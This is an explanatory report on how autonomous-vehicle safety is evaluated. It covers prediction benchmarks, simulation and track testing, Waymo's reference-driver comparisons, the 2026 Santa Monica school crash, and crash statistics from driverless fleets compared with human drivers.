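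Benchmarks usually give a predictor much cleaner input than it will get on the road. Chen and colleagues, for example, filled gaps in their tracks, smoothed them, removed false detections and checked everything twice. A moving car has to work with whatever its detector has produced so far. If the detector places a pedestrian 10 centimetres too far left in one frame and 10 centimetres too far right a tenth of a second later, her apparent sideways speed is wrong by 2 m/s. Over three seconds, that would put the forecast 6 metres out. Trackers average over several frames to prevent this, but averaging makes them slower to respond when she does turn.

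Track quality may explain some of the largest errors in Chen and colleagues' study. A drone can follow a scooter without interruption, but other traffic often blocks a car's view of one. After training on the Taiwanese drone data, MTR scored 26.49 on Waymo's car-based recordings, more than ten times worse than after training on Waymo's own data. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the change in viewpoint, although traffic also differs greatly between the two places.

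Clean tracks can also hide a fault completely. In Tempe, Uber's software discarded the woman's earlier positions whenever her label changed. A benchmark that supplied one continuous, correctly labelled track would never have triggered that rule. Developers therefore need to run the predictor on both their own detector's output and corrected tracks, and compare the results. If the error is much larger with the detector's output, improving the predictor alone won't solve the problem.

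### Which road users and conditions are hardest

Chen and colleagues broke down MTR's errors in Taiwan by type of road user, using test cases that they had selected for difficult behaviour.

| Road user | Error after training on Waymo's data | Error after training in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3.64 | 0.83 |
| Scooters and motorcycles | 8.69 | 1.16 |
| Pedestrians | 2.85 | 0.26 |

Scooters and motorcycles are the hardest to predict because they move fast and don't keep to lanes. Prediction errors are smallest for pedestrians, mainly because they cover less ground, but Chen and colleagues note that a pedestrian's intentions can still be harder to anticipate than a driver's. An error of 1 metre also matters more for someone standing at the kerb than for a car in the middle of its lane, so the small errors in the table don't mean that pedestrians are safe.

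Errors were also larger in more dangerous situations. The model trained in Taiwan had an error score of 0.90 when a road user was more than four seconds from colliding with a different type of road user, and 1.25 when the collision was less than two seconds away. An average over all traffic therefore understates the model's error in the situations where accurate predictions matter most.

Sideways movement also contributed to many of the collisions in planner tests. Chen and colleagues ran a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed in simulation, with other road users replaying their recorded movements. It caused collisions in 4% of the Taiwanese scenes, compared with 0.6% in nuPlan. Side contacts with pedestrians and two-wheelers occurred in 2.2% of the Taiwanese scenes, and frontal contacts in only 0.4%. The actual collision rate might be lower, because some real riders would have swerved or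 braked. Still, a benchmark that mainly checks for obstacles straight ahead would miss the most common kind of contact with these road users.

These breakdowns leave out several important groups and conditions. Chen and colleagues report a single figure for all pedestrians, so it's unclear whether the model does worse with children or wheelchair users. They compare different times only within the morning, which provides no evidence about night. PIE has no footage of rain. JAAD covers various kinds of weather, but neither Gesnouin and colleagues nor Landry and Akhloufi report results by weather or by age.

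Researchers could fill some of these gaps without recording new data. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, some data on crossing pedestrians already include their age group and gender. Wheelchair users are harder to study this way because ordinary recordings contain few of them. Reporting results separately for each group matters because an overall score, like average coverage, can hide large errors in a small group.

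Predictions are also hard to test when visibility is poor, because a car's own recording may not contain the path of someone the car couldn't see. *Occlusion-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (2025) introduces a model designed for obstructed views, but tests it on PIE and JAAD, which were both recorded from cars. With drone footage, a researcher could work out which road users a car at street level would have lost sight of, hide them from the model, and compare its forecast with where they went.

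### Whether a lower error means better driving

Bouzidi and colleagues tested whether reducing prediction error makes a car drive better by connecting several predictors to two planners and running them in the 50 difficult 15-second nuPlan scenes. One planner considered only the most probable path for each road user, and the other, a contingency planner, prepared for several. The "mini" models are smaller versions of the same designs, and the perfect predictor replayed what each road user went on to do.

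| Predictor | minADE₆ on familiar data | Collisions, single-path planner | Collisions, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | 0 m | 12% | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 14% | 6% |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.53 m | 10% | 4% |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 12% | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 16% | 2% |
| AutoBot | 0.60 m | 14% | 8% |
| AutoBot-Mini | 1.20 m | 14% | 4% |
| Extending current motion | 2.23 m | 18% | 4% |

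With the single-path planner, the car collided in 12% of the scenes even with perfect predictions of what everyone would do, so better prediction could not have prevented those crashes. Changing the planner helped far more than changing the predictor, which is good evidence for the contingency planning that Zheng and colleagues recommend.

Among the learned predictors, prediction accuracy was a poor guide to driving performance. MTR-Mini, which has 86% fewer parameters than the full MTR, ranked fifth on minADE, but with the contingency planner it had the fewest collisions and the best overall driving score. The exact ranking means little because each collision counts for 2 percentage points, and MTR-Mini had one collision while MTR had four. Accuracy still matters to some extent, since the contingency planner's overall score, which includes comfort and progress, was clearly lowest when the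 predictor merely extended current motion.

One reason for the mismatch is that most benchmarks evaluate a single forecast per scene, whereas a car makes a new one many times a second. AutoBot's forecasts changed much more than MTR's from one moment to the next. The two had the same minADE, but with the single-path planner, which had to keep changing its plan, AutoBot's driving score was 0.585 and MTR's was 0.697. A developer can measure these changes without a simulator by running the predictor on every frame of a recording.

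A larger study, *Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. Across 9,059 real-world scenarios, it found only a weak relationship between a predictor's average displacement error (ADE) and how well the car drove. The mismatch also affects end-to-end models, which plan the car's path themselves, so no separate planner can correct their errors. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) compared one such model's plans with the path a human had driven. The plans were closer to the human's path in runs that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 metres away) than in completed runs (2.0 metres). The worst faults were in the middle of the planned paths, where a score based on the endpoint would miss them.

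Researchers have proposed several replacements. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports collision rates and distance errors for every half second of a six-second run, so engineers can see when the car starts to go wrong. Nakamura and colleagues' regret measure assesses whether a wrong prediction led the planner to a worse action.

Da and colleagues instead combine accuracy with the variety of a model's predictions. A small network estimates how critical a scene is from the positions and movements of nearby vehicles. On a quiet highway, the score depends mostly on ADE. At a busy junction, it gives more weight to how widely the predicted paths spread, which Da and colleagues measure at each moment as

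D = √det(Σ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the predicted positions. D is proportional to the area of an ellipse drawn around them. Da and colleagues report that the combined score matches driving performance better than traditional error measures do.

Rewarding variety makes sense when a driver might turn or go straight, because the planner needs to prepare for both. But D doesn't depend on where the driver actually went, so a model could get a high D by predicting widely scattered paths that no driver would take, and the car might then slow down unnecessarily. Developers should therefore check that the more varied predictions include the true path more often and give it a reasonable probability.

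### People in a recording cannot respond

A recording alone isn't enough to determine whether the car would have crashed, even when the score takes the planner into account. Suppose a pedestrian waited at the kerb because the human driver who made the recording kept going at 30 mph. A predictor that predicted she would cross would get a poor score. But a car using that predictor would have slowed down, and she might then have crossed in front of it, whereas the recording contains only her response to the human driver.

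This matters less when a developer uses the test to look for weaknesses. If prediction errors for scooters double at unfamiliar junctions, the developer can record more scooters there and keep the car's speed down in the meantime. The same scenes are also worth recreating in a simulator, where the riders can react to what the car does.

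## Simulation, track tests and crash reconstructions

In a closed-loop simulation, the software under test drives a virtual car, and its braking and steering change what happens next. If the car slows down for a pedestrian at the kerb, the simulator moves the car to its new position, updates the pedestrian and runs the software again a fraction of a second later. Engineers can see whether a wrong prediction ends in a crash. They can also run scenes that would be too dangerous to stage with people, and repeat them for every software release. The accuracy of the results depends on how closely the simulated pedestrians, sensors and brakes match real ones.

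### How simulators produce traffic and sensor data

The simplest simulators replay a recording, so other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the virtual car does. Those movements stop making sense once the virtual car moves differently from the car that made the recording. If the virtual car brakes earlier than the human driver did, a replayed van may run into the back of it, although a real van driver would have braked. Replay can also hide a danger, because someone who waited for the human driver will still wait when the virtual car slows down.

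Other simulators use road users that respond to the car. Some follow written rules, such as keeping a safe distance, and others are controlled by a neural network trained to imitate recorded traffic. Rules are easy to inspect but tend to produce traffic that is too orderly. Networks produce more varied behaviour, but they learn mostly from uneventful driving because recordings contain few crashes. If every simulated driver makes room when the car cuts in, an unsafe planner can pass the test.

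Many simulators also skip perception and give the planner a list of objects with correct labels and positions. This is fast, but it would not have revealed the fault in Tempe, where the labels kept changing. To include perception, engineers can replay recorded camera and lidar data, which is realistic but only valid near the original path, since a camera two metres further left would have recorded a different scene. They can also build a three-dimensional model of the street and calculate what each sensor would detect from any position.

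A learned world model simulates driving without a hand-built street. Engineers train a network on recordings to predict how a scene will continue, often as video, after each action the car takes. It can generate combinations nobody has recorded, such as a scooter crossing a flooded junction. But it may have the same gaps as the driving software. If the training recordings contain few running children, the world model may generate children who move like small adults, and a predictor trained on similar recordings will handle them well. Small errors also build up, because each generated moment becomes the starting point for the next.

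### Finding rare dangers without exaggerating them

An adversarial search looks for dangerous scenes directly, which is faster than simulating ordinary traffic at random. It varies details such as a pedestrian's speed or the position of a parked van, keeps the changes that bring the car closer to a collision, and repeats. This can quickly expose a fault that normal driving might reveal once in several years. It can't show how common the fault is, because the search picks scenes for their danger. Without limits on how simulated people can behave, it also finds crashes that no car could avoid, such as a pedestrian jumping out one metre ahead.

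To estimate a crash rate, engineers can use importance sampling, which makes dangerous events more frequent in the simulation and then corrects for the change. Suppose that an oncoming driver cuts across the car's path in one real drive in a million (the numbers are invented), and engineers make this happen in one simulated drive in a hundred. Each resulting crash then counts as

0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001,

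or one ten-thousandth of a crash. If 10,000 simulated drives include 100 such manoeuvres and 20 crashes, the raw crash rate is one in 500 drives. After reweighting, it is one in five million. Engineers would need about 100 million ordinary simulated drives to see the same 20 crashes.

In general, if run i has probability p_i in real traffic and q_i in the test, and c_i is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate over n runs is

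(1/n) Σ (p_i / q_i) c_i

The correction works only if p is right, and p is hardest to measure for the rarest events. If drivers really cut across five times in a million drives, the true crash rate is five times the estimate. Running more simulations won't reveal this error.

If an event happens once in 1,000 real drives but q includes it only once in 100,000 test drives, a single crash of that kind has a weight of 100. That is as much as a million of the crashes in the first example, so one such crash can make the estimate jump. If the test completely leaves out an event that can cause crashes, the estimated rate will be too low by an unknown amount.

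In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Shuo Feng, Haowei Sun and colleagues trained simulated drivers to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre. Because most normal driving is uneventful and gives a network little to learn from, they cut the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones. They then drove a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks while its software responded to simulated vehicles. The method evaluated the car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic. Several of the same researchers later released TeraSim (2025), an open-source traffic simulator that generates dangerous events and estimates crash rates.

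### Checking the simulator on a track

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo tested its software before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The account is four years old and Waymo's tools have changed since, but it is unusually detailed.

Waymo staged dangerous encounters on a closed track and recorded them with a car's sensors. The test staff first rehearsed with only one person or vehicle moving at a time, and marked a line that the other participants were not to cross. They used mannequins where an encounter was too risky for people. Engineers then made simulations from the recordings, sometimes changing a road user's speed or position to turn a safe encounter into a near-collision. They generated the sensor data for scenes the staff couldn't stage, such as those at high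 speed or involving light rail.

Timing needs particular care in these simulations. In the earlier example of a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, the car had about 0.4 seconds to spare, so a simulator that left out a tenth of a second of computing time would overstate that margin by a quarter. Waymo's engineers measured how long each software module took on the road and gave the simulated module a delay that the real one exceeded only 5% of the time.

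To check the simulator as a whole, Waymo ran about 70 of the scenes on the track with the same software, using soft pedestrian and cyclist mannequins. A safety driver sat at the wheel, but the car stayed in automated mode even if it was about to hit a mannequin. The simulator passed if it produced at least as many collisions in total as the track tests, and if the simulated car was level with or ahead of the real one in most scenes. A simulated car that is further ahead has braked later or less hard, so the simulation is conservative.

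Kusano and colleagues report that the simulator was conservative in this sense, but don't give the number of collisions. Comparing totals could also hide mistakes about individual scenes. If the simulated car hit five mannequins and the real car hit four different ones, the simulator would meet the first criterion while being wrong about all nine scenes. Even agreement in all 70 scenes would only rule out, with 95% confidence, disagreement in more than about 4% of similar scenes. Waymo could use this check only for soft targets, because the real car might hit them, but 52% of the scenes in its full test involved other vehicles.

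Waymo also repeated the whole evaluation about ten times with unchanged software. The share of collisions in a group of scenes rarely changed by more than 1.5%, and the share of serious-injury events rarely changed by more than 0.6%. Engineers can therefore attribute a larger difference between two releases to the software, although a simulator can make the same error in every run.

Independent comparisons of simulated and real outcomes are harder to find. After the Tempe crash, Volvo's simulations and Thatcham Research's track tests both showed that the factory braking system would have avoided the pedestrian or slowed the car substantially. That agreement is encouraging, but it concerns one crash at one speed. Simulated crashes can also be much less severe than reconstructed real ones, as happens when researchers put an unresponsive virtual driver into recordings of everyday driving. A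 developer who tested a braking system only on such crashes could misjudge how many injuries it would prevent.

### Which scenes go into the test

Waymo began with scenes from its earlier service in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and looked for ways the new areas differed. Its cars encountered eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas. In San Francisco, they were 50 times as likely to come across more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds. Engineers added scenes in which someone breaks away from a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk, or a person jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry. They also reran the entire test with simulated light fog.

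The final test contained more than 13,000 scenes. To find out what was missing, Waymo compared it with collisions that simulations showed would have happened if a safety driver had not taken over on the road. Of the 419 simulated collisions that began with another road user's mistake, 106 (25%) had no equivalent in the test. Nearly half of those 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) had already used this kind of simulation and counted the simulated contacts alongside the real ones.

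The gap is large for such ordinary manoeuvres, and Waymo found it only because it had already driven in the city with people at the wheel. A developer entering a new city should expect a similar gap, and should probably keep safety drivers in its cars until new collisions of this kind are rare.

Waymo didn't use an adaptive search to choose these scenes, partly because releases are hard to compare when they have faced different tests. It used other simulations to look for unknown faults. The scenes also aren't weighted by how often they occur in traffic, so engineers can't turn the results into a crash rate, and passing the test means only that the software did as well as a chosen benchmark.

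### The attentive driver used as a benchmark

The benchmark is a reference driver model called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), which represents a sober driver who is looking at the danger when it begins. No real population drives that well, since everyone looks away sometimes. Waymo had been comparing its software with a simulated human since at least 2020, when *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* described an early version. UN rules also use reference drivers, with different formulas.

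The most important part of the model is the response time. Older methods used fixed values, such as 1.5 seconds for a surprise, but people respond faster to a sudden, obvious danger than to one that develops gradually. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2024), all of Waymo, set out their alternative in *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*. The model uses the time between the first sign of a surprising event and the point at which it has become clear, and fits a straight line to data from human drivers:

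response time = a + b × (time for the danger to become clear)

For example, if a were 0.5 seconds and b were 0.5 (invented values), a child who runs into view in 0.2 seconds would get a response after 0.6 seconds, and a car that takes two seconds to drift out of its lane would get one after 1.5 seconds. Lowering a makes the benchmark stricter, and Waymo used a lower value for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles because they are more easily hurt. Kusano and colleagues don't publish the actual values, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the test was.

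Once the reference driver responds, the simulator tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and uses whichever ends best. This selection makes the benchmark harder to beat, because a real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome. Researchers still know much less about how drivers make that choice than about their response times. *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025) studies the choice with people in a driving simulator. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single model that covers more of what drivers do in an emergency.

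Waymo sorted the scenes into 35 groups by type of conflict. In each group, its software could not have more collisions or more serious-injury events than the reference driver. An event counted as serious if the estimated chance of a serious injury was at least 10% for most people outside a car, or 1.5% for a child on foot. The software passed in San Francisco and Phoenix. Judging each group separately prevents good results with vehicles from hiding bad ones with pedestrians, but a weakness in one rare type of scene can still go unnoticed within its group. The test also leaves out any later crash that the car's emergency braking might cause, such as a motorcyclist running into it from behind.

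The comparison is also limited because its benchmark depends on how the automated car was driving before the emergency. In a group of scenes with crossing pedestrians, a new release collided more often than the old one because it had started braking for people instead of passing close to them. The difference almost vanished when the releases were measured against the reference driver, because the car's new approach also changed the point at which the reference driver began to respond.

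### Reconstructed fatal crashes

Waymo has also tested its software in reconstructions of real fatal crashes. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compares the software with the same reference driver in 16 conflicts that other people had started. The software did better in every conflict. It removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, compared with 84% for the reference driver, so it left less than half as much risk. The 84% figure already appears in Kusano and colleagues' 2022 paper, so these results probably describe software that is at least four years old.

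Reconstructions have the advantage of testing a car against dangers that nobody at the company invented. But engineers have to infer speeds and paths from the evidence left after the crash, and assume that the other driver would have done the same thing in front of a different car. The sample is also small and includes only crashes that human drivers had. An automated car might avoid all of these and still have crashes that a person wouldn't, as when two Waymo cars hit a truck being towed backwards.

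Scanlon and colleagues distinguish avoiding a conflict from responding well once in one, and they measure only the response. People argued publicly about that distinction after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica.

### Santa Monica, 23 January 2026

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the crash based on video. At about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and turned left into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queueing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and quickly crossed the street in front of it, from behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

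Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge. The car hit her at under 6 mph, and Waymo used a model to estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit her at 14 mph. Waymo called this difference "a demonstration of the material safety benefit" of its software. The response-time method behind the model has been peer-reviewed, but Waymo's statement doesn't include the inputs it used for this crash.

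The braking formula gives a rough estimate of how much later the simulated human braked than the car. At 7 m/s², a car needs 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph and 1.3 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The simulated human therefore started braking 2.3 metres later, which is 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. A computer could plausibly react that much faster than an attentive person, and at higher speeds the difference could save a life.

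But in Waymo's comparison, the human is also driving at 17 mph when the girl appears. The table illustrates what happens if the approach speed changes too, assuming the same braking and the same distance to the girl.

| Approach speed | Impact speed, braking as promptly as the Waymo car | Impact speed, braking 0.3 seconds later |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | stops in time | 11 mph |
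| 13 mph | stops in time | 6 mph |
| 11 mph | stops in time | stops in time |

A person with the slower reaction who approached at 13 mph would have hit the girl no harder than the Waymo car did, and at 11 mph would not have hit her at all. Going 4 mph slower would have had about the same effect here as reacting 0.3 seconds sooner. The girl came from the left and the car hit her with its right side, so she had already crossed most of its path. A slower car would also have arrived later, and she might have got clear by then.

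Waymo's figure is thus evidence that its car reacted well, but not that 17 mph was a suitable speed.

The speed was probably legal. The limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers from this that the car was likely speeding moments before. That doesn't follow, because the car had just turned from a stop sign and could have left the zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph in that distance by accelerating gently. The NTSB has not said how fast it was going when it left the zone.

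A legal speed can still be too fast for the circumstances. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", noting that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Koopman told Axios for *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of a school drop-off or taken another route. He points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. George Mason professor Missy Cummings wants Waymo to release its video so others can see what the girl was doing before she emerged.

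Koopman's objection seems right, but someone still has to work out how fast a careful driver would have gone. Many parents may pass that queue at 20 mph. A fairer reference model would set its own speed, perhaps based on measurements of how careful drivers pass schools at drop-off time when no child is in the road. Engineers could then simulate children emerging at many different moments, not only the moment in this crash. More caution would add little delay, as driving 50 metres at 11 mph instead of 17 takes less than four seconds longer.

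Neither federal agency appears to have reached a conclusion. The NTSB's account, released on 3 March, is preliminary, and The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* mentioned NHTSA's investigation in November without reporting an outcome. NHTSA has asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones and groups of children, what simulations it has run, and what paths its software predicted for the people nearby. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

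## Crash statistics from deployed fleets

Crash counts from public roads, unlike simulated crash rates, don't depend on how realistically a simulator models people. They also measure the injuries that all the other testing is meant to prevent. But serious crashes are rare, so a fleet has to drive a very long way before anyone can conclude much from its record.

### What a crash-free record can rule out

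Suppose a car completes n trials, which could be miles or left turns, without a crash. If each trial has the same independent chance p of a crash, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, a value of p is implausible if it would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest plausible value therefore satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

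p ≈ 3/n

Before the left-turn crash that led to its 2022 recall, Cruise's software had made 123,560 unprotected left turns. Even if none of those turns had ended in a crash, the statistical rule of three would rule out, with 95% confidence, only crash rates above 3 in 123,560, or about one in 41,000. A fleet making 1,000 such turns a day could still average one crash every six weeks.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to deaths. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would need

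3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. Estimating that death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the company would have to observe about 96 deaths.

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, about the distance in the first calculation. It drove most of them while running a public service, so Kalra and Paddock were right that a developer can't get this evidence before release.

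The record also includes at least one death. According to the Arizona Daily Star's *Data*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and was hit by another car. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths meaningfully with those involving human drivers. Human drivers in its cities would probably have been in about six fatal crashes over the same distance, so the difference would be statistically clear only if Waymo had been in no more than one.

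Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that the rule also assumes no important changes to the system or the way people use it during the count. But robotaxi companies keep changing their software and moving into new areas.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

Crashes that cause injuries are common enough to compare Waymo with human drivers. Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that NHTSA has required since 2021. It uses police records to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The table covers crashes in which someone reported an injury. The last column is calculated from the counts and treats the human estimate as exact.

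| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84% to 97%) |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74% to 94%) |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% (63% to 92%) |
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% (94% to 98%) |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% (36% to 58%) |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% (90% to over 99%) |

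Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes across all crash types. Its figures imply three crashes with a serious or fatal injury, against about 58 expected, a 95% reduction.

The newest peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. It found that Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Waymo's crash rate was not significantly higher than the human rate in any of the 11 crash types.

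Waymo has a stake in these results, so the best check is an independent study from IIHS, the insurers' research group. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers. Waymo had 64 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with an interval of 60% to 75%.

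Waymo told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the IIHS study confirms the company's earlier analyses. It does for crashes overall, but its results for pedestrians and cyclists are much less certain. One crash involved a pedestrian, for a rate 0.24 times the human rate (interval 0.03 to 1.69). Three involved cyclists, for a rate 1.19 times the human rate (interval 0.38 to 3.69). By itself, the study can't show that Waymo's cars are safer around pedestrians or cyclists. It also relies on Waymo's mileage figures, as does every other estimate of the company's crash rate.

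### Matching the location

The two sources disagree about cyclists by more than chance can easily explain. The table shows that the main reason is the human benchmark.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars, company count | Human drivers, company benchmark | Waymo's cars, IIHS count | Human drivers, IIHS benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Cyclist | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

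Waymo gives more weight to the human crash rate in the parts of a city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues used human crash rates for whole urban areas, so their San Francisco figure includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Robotaxis spend much of their time on dense central streets, where any driver would meet more pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's approach is therefore probably fairer, although it also makes its cars look safer by comparison. The company publishes the data behind the adjustment, so outsiders can check it.

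As a rough test, applying the IIHS benchmark to all 271.3 million miles gives about 23 pedestrian crashes and 14 cyclist crashes for human drivers. Waymo had 7 pedestrian crashes and 9 cyclist crashes with injuries. The difference for pedestrians is still clear, but the difference for cyclists could easily be chance. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians is therefore fairly robust, while the evidence about cyclists depends heavily on how well Waymo matched its human benchmark to the streets where its cars drive.

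The mix of cities in the IIHS study has little effect on the overall result, even though Waymo did more than half of its driving in Phoenix. Weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's miles there makes Waymo's overall crash rate 67% lower than the human rate, instead of 68%. But the results differ a lot between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes.

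### Which crashes to count

Until June 2025, NHTSA required companies to report almost any contact. Even now, Waymo says that in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers rarely report such bumps to the police. About half of all human crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

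Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by reading the description of each crash and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported it. The choice of threshold can reverse the result:

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with 4.06 for human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that passed the basic checks | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Those judged reportable or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
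| Only those judged clearly reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row is unfair because it compares minor scrapes with police-reported crashes. The middle row is the most sensible comparison, but it depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes were reportable. They checked those judgements against signs of police involvement. These appeared in 16% of the crashes they had called unreportable and 68% of those they had called clearly reportable. They concluded that their count was, if anything, too high. But their percentages imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes they studied across all companies, slightly more than the 159 they counted as possibly reportable. The count therefore looks about right rather than too high.

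Waymo raises the injury crash figure for human drivers because it assumes that 32% of these crashes go unreported. Without this correction, its reported 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The 32% is a national estimate and may not suit every city, but even a large error wouldn't eliminate the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

A simpler mistake is to compare crashes with crashed vehicles. Two cars that hit each other make one crash but two crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the human figure has to count vehicles too. In 2022, US police recorded about 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the lower figure would make a robotaxi fleet's crash rate, relative to human drivers, look about 70% higher than it is.

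### Objections to the comparison

Robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect in driverless crashes from several companies. Of the driverless crashes serious enough to compare, 28% caused an injury, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. The driverless share rose to 44% when Jang counted only occupied robotaxis, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

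Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, including people outside its cars. It also points out that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are down by 82% as well. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the improvement, and they can't explain the low number of injured pedestrians. But they probably do make the reduction in injury crashes between vehicles look larger than it is.

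Teoh and colleagues object more broadly that doing better than the average human doesn't make a car "safe", because that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo says that comparing its cars with the average shows how they change safety on today's roads, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both are right, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful friend's car needs a stricter comparison than the human average.

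Waymo also says that no public data allow a comparison with taxi or ride-hail drivers across a wide range of crash types. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) attempted a narrower comparison in San Francisco, using records from Uber and other sources. It found that automated cars with safety drivers crashed about as often as human drivers. At the time, Waymo had reported only about a million driverless pilot miles, far too few to say much about serious injuries.

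Insurance claims data don't depend on what people report to the police. Waymo cites a 25-million-mile study with the insurer Swiss Re in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. The reduction was still 90% compared with vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer safety equipment explains very little of the difference. The study is useful support from a separate kind of data, although Waymo took part in it.

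Another concern is that the companies write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to sort crashes from these descriptions, then compared the results with the recorded points of contact. The records indicated that the automated car had struck the other party in 26 crashes. The model classified only seven of those crashes that way, apparently because its output reflected the company's framing. Teoh and colleagues read the same kind of descriptions to decide which vehicle struck the other, and people may be swayed in the same way.

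### Software that changes during the count

Waymo pools all its driverless miles, although its software has changed many times. It says, correctly, that smaller samples would weaken the statistics, but the pooled crash rate changes very slowly after a bad release. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes over the last 10 million of the 271.3 million miles, it would add about seven crashes, and the overall reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to 81%.

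Comparing successive totals helps a little. In a June update covering just over 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) also reported 82% fewer injury crashes. In Phoenix, the cumulative injury-crash rate fell from 0.58 per million miles at the end of 2025 to 0.56 at the end of June, so the rate for the first half of 2026 alone must have been about 0.5. There is therefore no sign that performance there got worse, but the totals can't show whether an individual release was better or worse than the one before.

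### What is known about other companies

IIHS says that Waymo is the only company that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate other companies' crash rates. Zoox had 53 crashes in the study's final sample, 10 of them possibly reportable to the police, but without its mileage we can't tell whether that is a good or a bad record.

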